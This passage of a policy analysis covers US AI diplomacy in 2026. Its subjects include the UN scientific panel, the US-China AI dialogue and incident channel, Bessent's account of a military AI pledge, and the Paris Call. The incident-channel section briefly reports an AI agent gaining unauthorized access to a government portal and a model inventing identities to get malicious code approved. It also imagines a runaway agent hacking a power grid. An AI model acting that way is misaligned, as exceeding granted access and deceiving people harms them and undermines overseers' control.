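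The Action Plan also conflicts somewhat with this respect for sovereignty. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans* criticized the plan for pressing allies to follow American export controls under threat of penalty, and for generally trying to make them dependent on American technology. The administration could answer that export controls protect US security, but allies that lose sales because of American tariffs may feel that their independence has suffered more than it would from a UN report.

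Kratsios also objected to bureaucracy, and the slow progress of the Council of Europe convention gives his objection some support. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, quoted by Newsday, argued that AI is moving so fast that governments without much technical expertise need the panel's independent scientific advice to keep up. The Assembly appointed the panel's members less than six months after creating it. Guterres's argument and the quick appointments are a reasonable defense of shared research, but they do not show that the UN could write or revise technical rules fast enough.

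The administration had good reason to be concerned about Chinese influence. At the Security Council, China promised 200 training programs on AI and the digital economy for developing countries and promoted its proposal for a global AI cooperation organization. The Atlantic Council welcomed the plan's aim of countering China in international bodies. But the United States has to persuade other countries in those bodies, and only Paraguay voted with it on the panel. It also cannot assume that exports will win them over. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) notes that Chinese companies offer capable open models, which countries worried about sovereignty may prefer to a contract with an American provider.

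The administration's argument that regulation favors incumbents has some merit, since fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms. Sierra Leone's foreign minister argued the opposite at the Security Council, saying that a few countries and private companies already hold so much power over AI that a global framework is needed to limit the consequences. Kratsios's own figures support the minister's point. The four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and spending on that scale would be a barrier to new competitors even without regulation. Whether rules add to that barrier depends on their design. Governments could exempt small developers or apply the strictest duties only to the most capable models.

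CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* connects the administration's opposition to global rules with its skepticism about existential dangers from AI. If those dangers are speculative, international rules have drawbacks and little benefit. But the Action Plan itself warns about cyberattacks and biological weapons, threats that can cross borders and do not depend on speculation about human extinction. Axios pointed out in September 2025 that if an AI disaster occurred, the United States might be outside any global agreement on how to deal with it.

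## May to December 2026: rejection of global oversight and arrangements with China

Trump and Xi discussed AI at each of their three meetings between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Their governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents, and an American official reported an understanding on military AI. None of these arrangements is binding. During the same months, the administration continued to oppose international oversight of AI and did not join a new declaration on AI safety.

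### The Beijing summit

American and Chinese officials were discussing a protocol on AI safety around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, had made the subject more urgent. According to American press reports cited by The Wire China, the AI topics on the agenda were unexpected behavior by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. Neither government confirmed this.

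The White House published no result on AI, and its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention the subject. The fact sheet covers Iran, North Korea, two new boards for trade and investment, and Chinese purchases, including 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year of farm products. Two days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman announced that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

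The last official US-China dialogue on AI had been the Geneva meeting of May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. The channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, which Asia Society attributes mainly to how the channel was staffed.

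This time the trade negotiators took charge of the AI talks. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cited Reuters, this was because the trade teams already met often and had a fairly stable channel. The analysis predicted that the talks would therefore lean toward trade questions, including export controls.

### Two announcements in September

On September 22, Trump told the UN General Assembly that international control of AI was a "globalist scheme". Three days later the White House announced that the United States and China had set up a dialogue on AI and would create an incident channel.

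The two announcements are legally compatible. Trump objected to an international authority over AI, and a dialogue between two governments gives nobody authority over either of them. But by agreeing to the arrangement with China, the administration conceded that some AI risks need diplomacy, a position that is hard to detect in his speech.

AI risk had become a much bigger political issue that month. A researcher had resigned publicly from Anthropic over the danger of superintelligent AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for stricter regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that regulation would require cooperation with China. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump called fears of existential risk a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the AI race. Chinese leaders and state media dismissed Amodei's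 warnings as fearmongering meant to help the United States win it.

Both governments softened their tone before the summit. The weekend before, their trade teams held talks on AI that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used those talks to press for the incident channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). At the White House on September 24, Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue and jointly guard against malicious use of AI. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasted Xi's call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs.

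### The American and Chinese texts

The White House published its account in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own the next day. The passages on AI in the two accounts are nearly identical.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
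| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on establishing it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

The most visible difference is the name of the technology. Trump had ordered the change to "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The American term covers AI in general, so the channel is not limited to systems that surpass human ability.

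The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China did not confirm this. When asked about the change, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American wording and that all sides could discuss the matter further, according to China Military Online's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on AI* (2026). The Chinese text kept "AI". The disagreement is trivial, but it shows why a White House account of what Xi agreed to is weaker evidence than a joint text.

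The evidence for the dialogue and the channel is much better because both governments published the same commitments. These are still political commitments. Despite the word "agreed", neither text contains detailed duties or a date of entry into force, and the two governments did not announce a signed agreement on AI.

China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two countries planned to sign a memorandum of understanding on a related subject, crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum could be binding, depending on its wording.

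### What the incident channel leaves undefined

The September texts give the AI channel only one sentence, whereas the 1963 hotline memorandum had a detailed technical annex. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

The definition affects whether two incidents from earlier in 2026 would count. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. In August, the public learned that an Anthropic model had invented identities during a security test and contacted real people to get malicious code approved. The United States would probably not have had to tell China about either incident if the channel covers only those that affect the other country, but both would count if it covers dangerous behavior by widely used models.

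The most urgent use of the channel would be to prevent a misunderstanding. If an American company lost control of an AI agent and it broke into a Chinese power company's network, the Chinese government might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick message could explain what had happened, but Chinese officials might not believe it, because a government that had launched a real attack would also have reason to send such a message. The channel would therefore work better if the two sides also agreed on what technical evidence to send with an alert.

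Neither text names the offices that will staff the channel. Bessent led the talks, but the Treasury is unlikely to be the first part of the US government to hear about a runaway AI agent. The administration's accord with American AI companies is voluntary, so it does not oblige them to report such an incident to the government.

The two texts also don't specify what follows an alert. Neither requires the sender to report an incident at all, or the recipient to reply, help contain the incident or keep the information secret.

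In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, the researchers Godek and Elmgren had already proposed filling some of these gaps with a standing body that would draw on the two militaries' regular talks about safety at sea. They found that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in them. The September texts provide for one more meeting and set almost no limits on its subject.

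### November and the Shenzhen meeting

By November the channel still seemed to be at the planning stage. In a speech in New York, Bessent announced that the two countries had launched a new dialogue on AI, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. But he described a channel for risk notices as something he hoped to build with China, according to *US to Focus on "Super Intelligence" in Talks with China* (2026) from the Chinese news site ifeng. He also wanted the two sides to compare how they test large models.

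Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue in November. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the exchange promised for that month would be the presidents' next meeting. If so, it took place on November 19 in Shenzhen, where both were attending the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit.

The meeting produced three different accounts of what the leaders had said about AI:

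- China's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), has Xi urging the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump, in this account, wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".
- Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimal guardrails, but that they had not discussed what "minimal" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
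- Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne carried the Reuters report as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Bessent's claim of a military pledge is the most important and the least well documented. China's account contains no such pledge, and the administration does not appear to have published a text of one. Bessent described the pledge in several ways in the same interview. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

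These versions would have very different effects. A rule about "any" military decision would be hard to reconcile with the guns on many warships that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. It would also be stricter than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Under the last version, a commander could launch a swarm of drones and let them choose their own targets, because a human would have been involved in the launch.

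The understanding invites comparison with the statement that Biden and Xi made in Lima two years earlier.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | White House readout | Bessent's television interview |
| Chinese confirmation | Yes, on nuclear weapons | None in the official account of the meeting |
| Verb | The leaders "affirmed" | The leaders "agreed", in Bessent's words |
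| Decisions covered | The use of nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions" or "major military actions" |
| Human role | "Human control" | Humans "involved" |
| Other commitments | Develop military AI prudently and responsibly | Other safeguards, which Bessent did not specify |
| Legal obligation | None | None |
| Verification | None | None |

The Shenzhen understanding is broader because it extends to conventional weapons. It is also weaker, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, and because the United States would have only Bessent's recollection to point to if China later denied having made the promise. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

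Congress may not get a text either, if the promise was only oral.

### The Paris Call, autonomous weapons and the G20

The administration had several chances to join wider efforts that autumn. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States and China did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

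The promise of shared alerts resembles the channel that Washington had just agreed to set up with Beijing, so the administration had no obvious objection to exchanging warnings. It may have been wary of the testing provisions, or of endorsing a multilateral text on AI safety after refusing the one in Paris in 2025.

Trump restated his general position to foreign leaders on November 19, the day he met Xi. He said that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). That position allows the minimal guardrails he mentioned to NBC, if they stay vague or voluntary.

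Two days later, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after more than a decade of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reported that experts have two years to write the text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement. Russia has also resisted binding rules.

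The American proposal continued the Biden administration's opposition to a treaty on these weapons. It is also somewhat at odds with Bessent's account of Shenzhen. If the United States and China really accept that humans must be involved in every military decision, they have already conceded much of what supporters of a treaty want and could propose that wording in Geneva. But the wording would not restrict most autonomous weapons if the two countries accept it only for the launch of major operations.

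On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The administration has rejected independent oversight more consistently than anything else.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects them to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce there, and its report does not list an AI agreement among the unfinished business.

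### The argument over cooperating with China

Supporters of the arrangements see them as a first step between rivals who do not trust each other, and think that demanding binding rules at the start would probably produce no agreement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that red lines and limits on releasing models should come only after the two sides have gradually built confidence. They could start by comparing how they handle a few narrow technical risks. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University likewise argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

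The September summit gave this view some support. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that working-level talks and crisis mechanisms could make stability between the countries more durable than personal diplomacy alone could. The AI commitment also became firmer. It was missing from the American fact sheet in May, but both governments published it in September.

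Two months after the announcement, neither government had published a definition of an incident or named an office to receive alerts. The earlier Geneva channel lapsed after one meeting, and nothing in the new texts would prevent the new channel from lapsing too.

Competition also limits what the talks can achieve. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers.

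Brookings favors keeping the safety talks separate from any dialogue on export controls. That is sensible because China could otherwise make its cooperation on safety depend on access to chips. But separating them will be difficult while the same trade teams handle both.

Some of the strongest objections to cooperation came from the administration itself. On September 26, the day after the White House announced the dialogue, Trump spoke against cooperating with China on AI. The administration argued that the leading country should not share what it has. Earlier that month, Trump had said, "Whoever wins with AI wins." After Shenzhen, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between staying ahead and the military understanding.

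The argument is persuasive for chips, model weights and training methods, which China could use to catch up, but less so for incident warnings. The United States could tell China that an AI agent had escaped, which networks it was attacking and how to recognize it, without explaining how to build one. Comparing test methods is a harder case, because a detailed test for hacking ability can reveal what the best American models can do and which weaknesses they exploit. The two countries could leave out such tests and still agree on what counts as an incident and whom to call.
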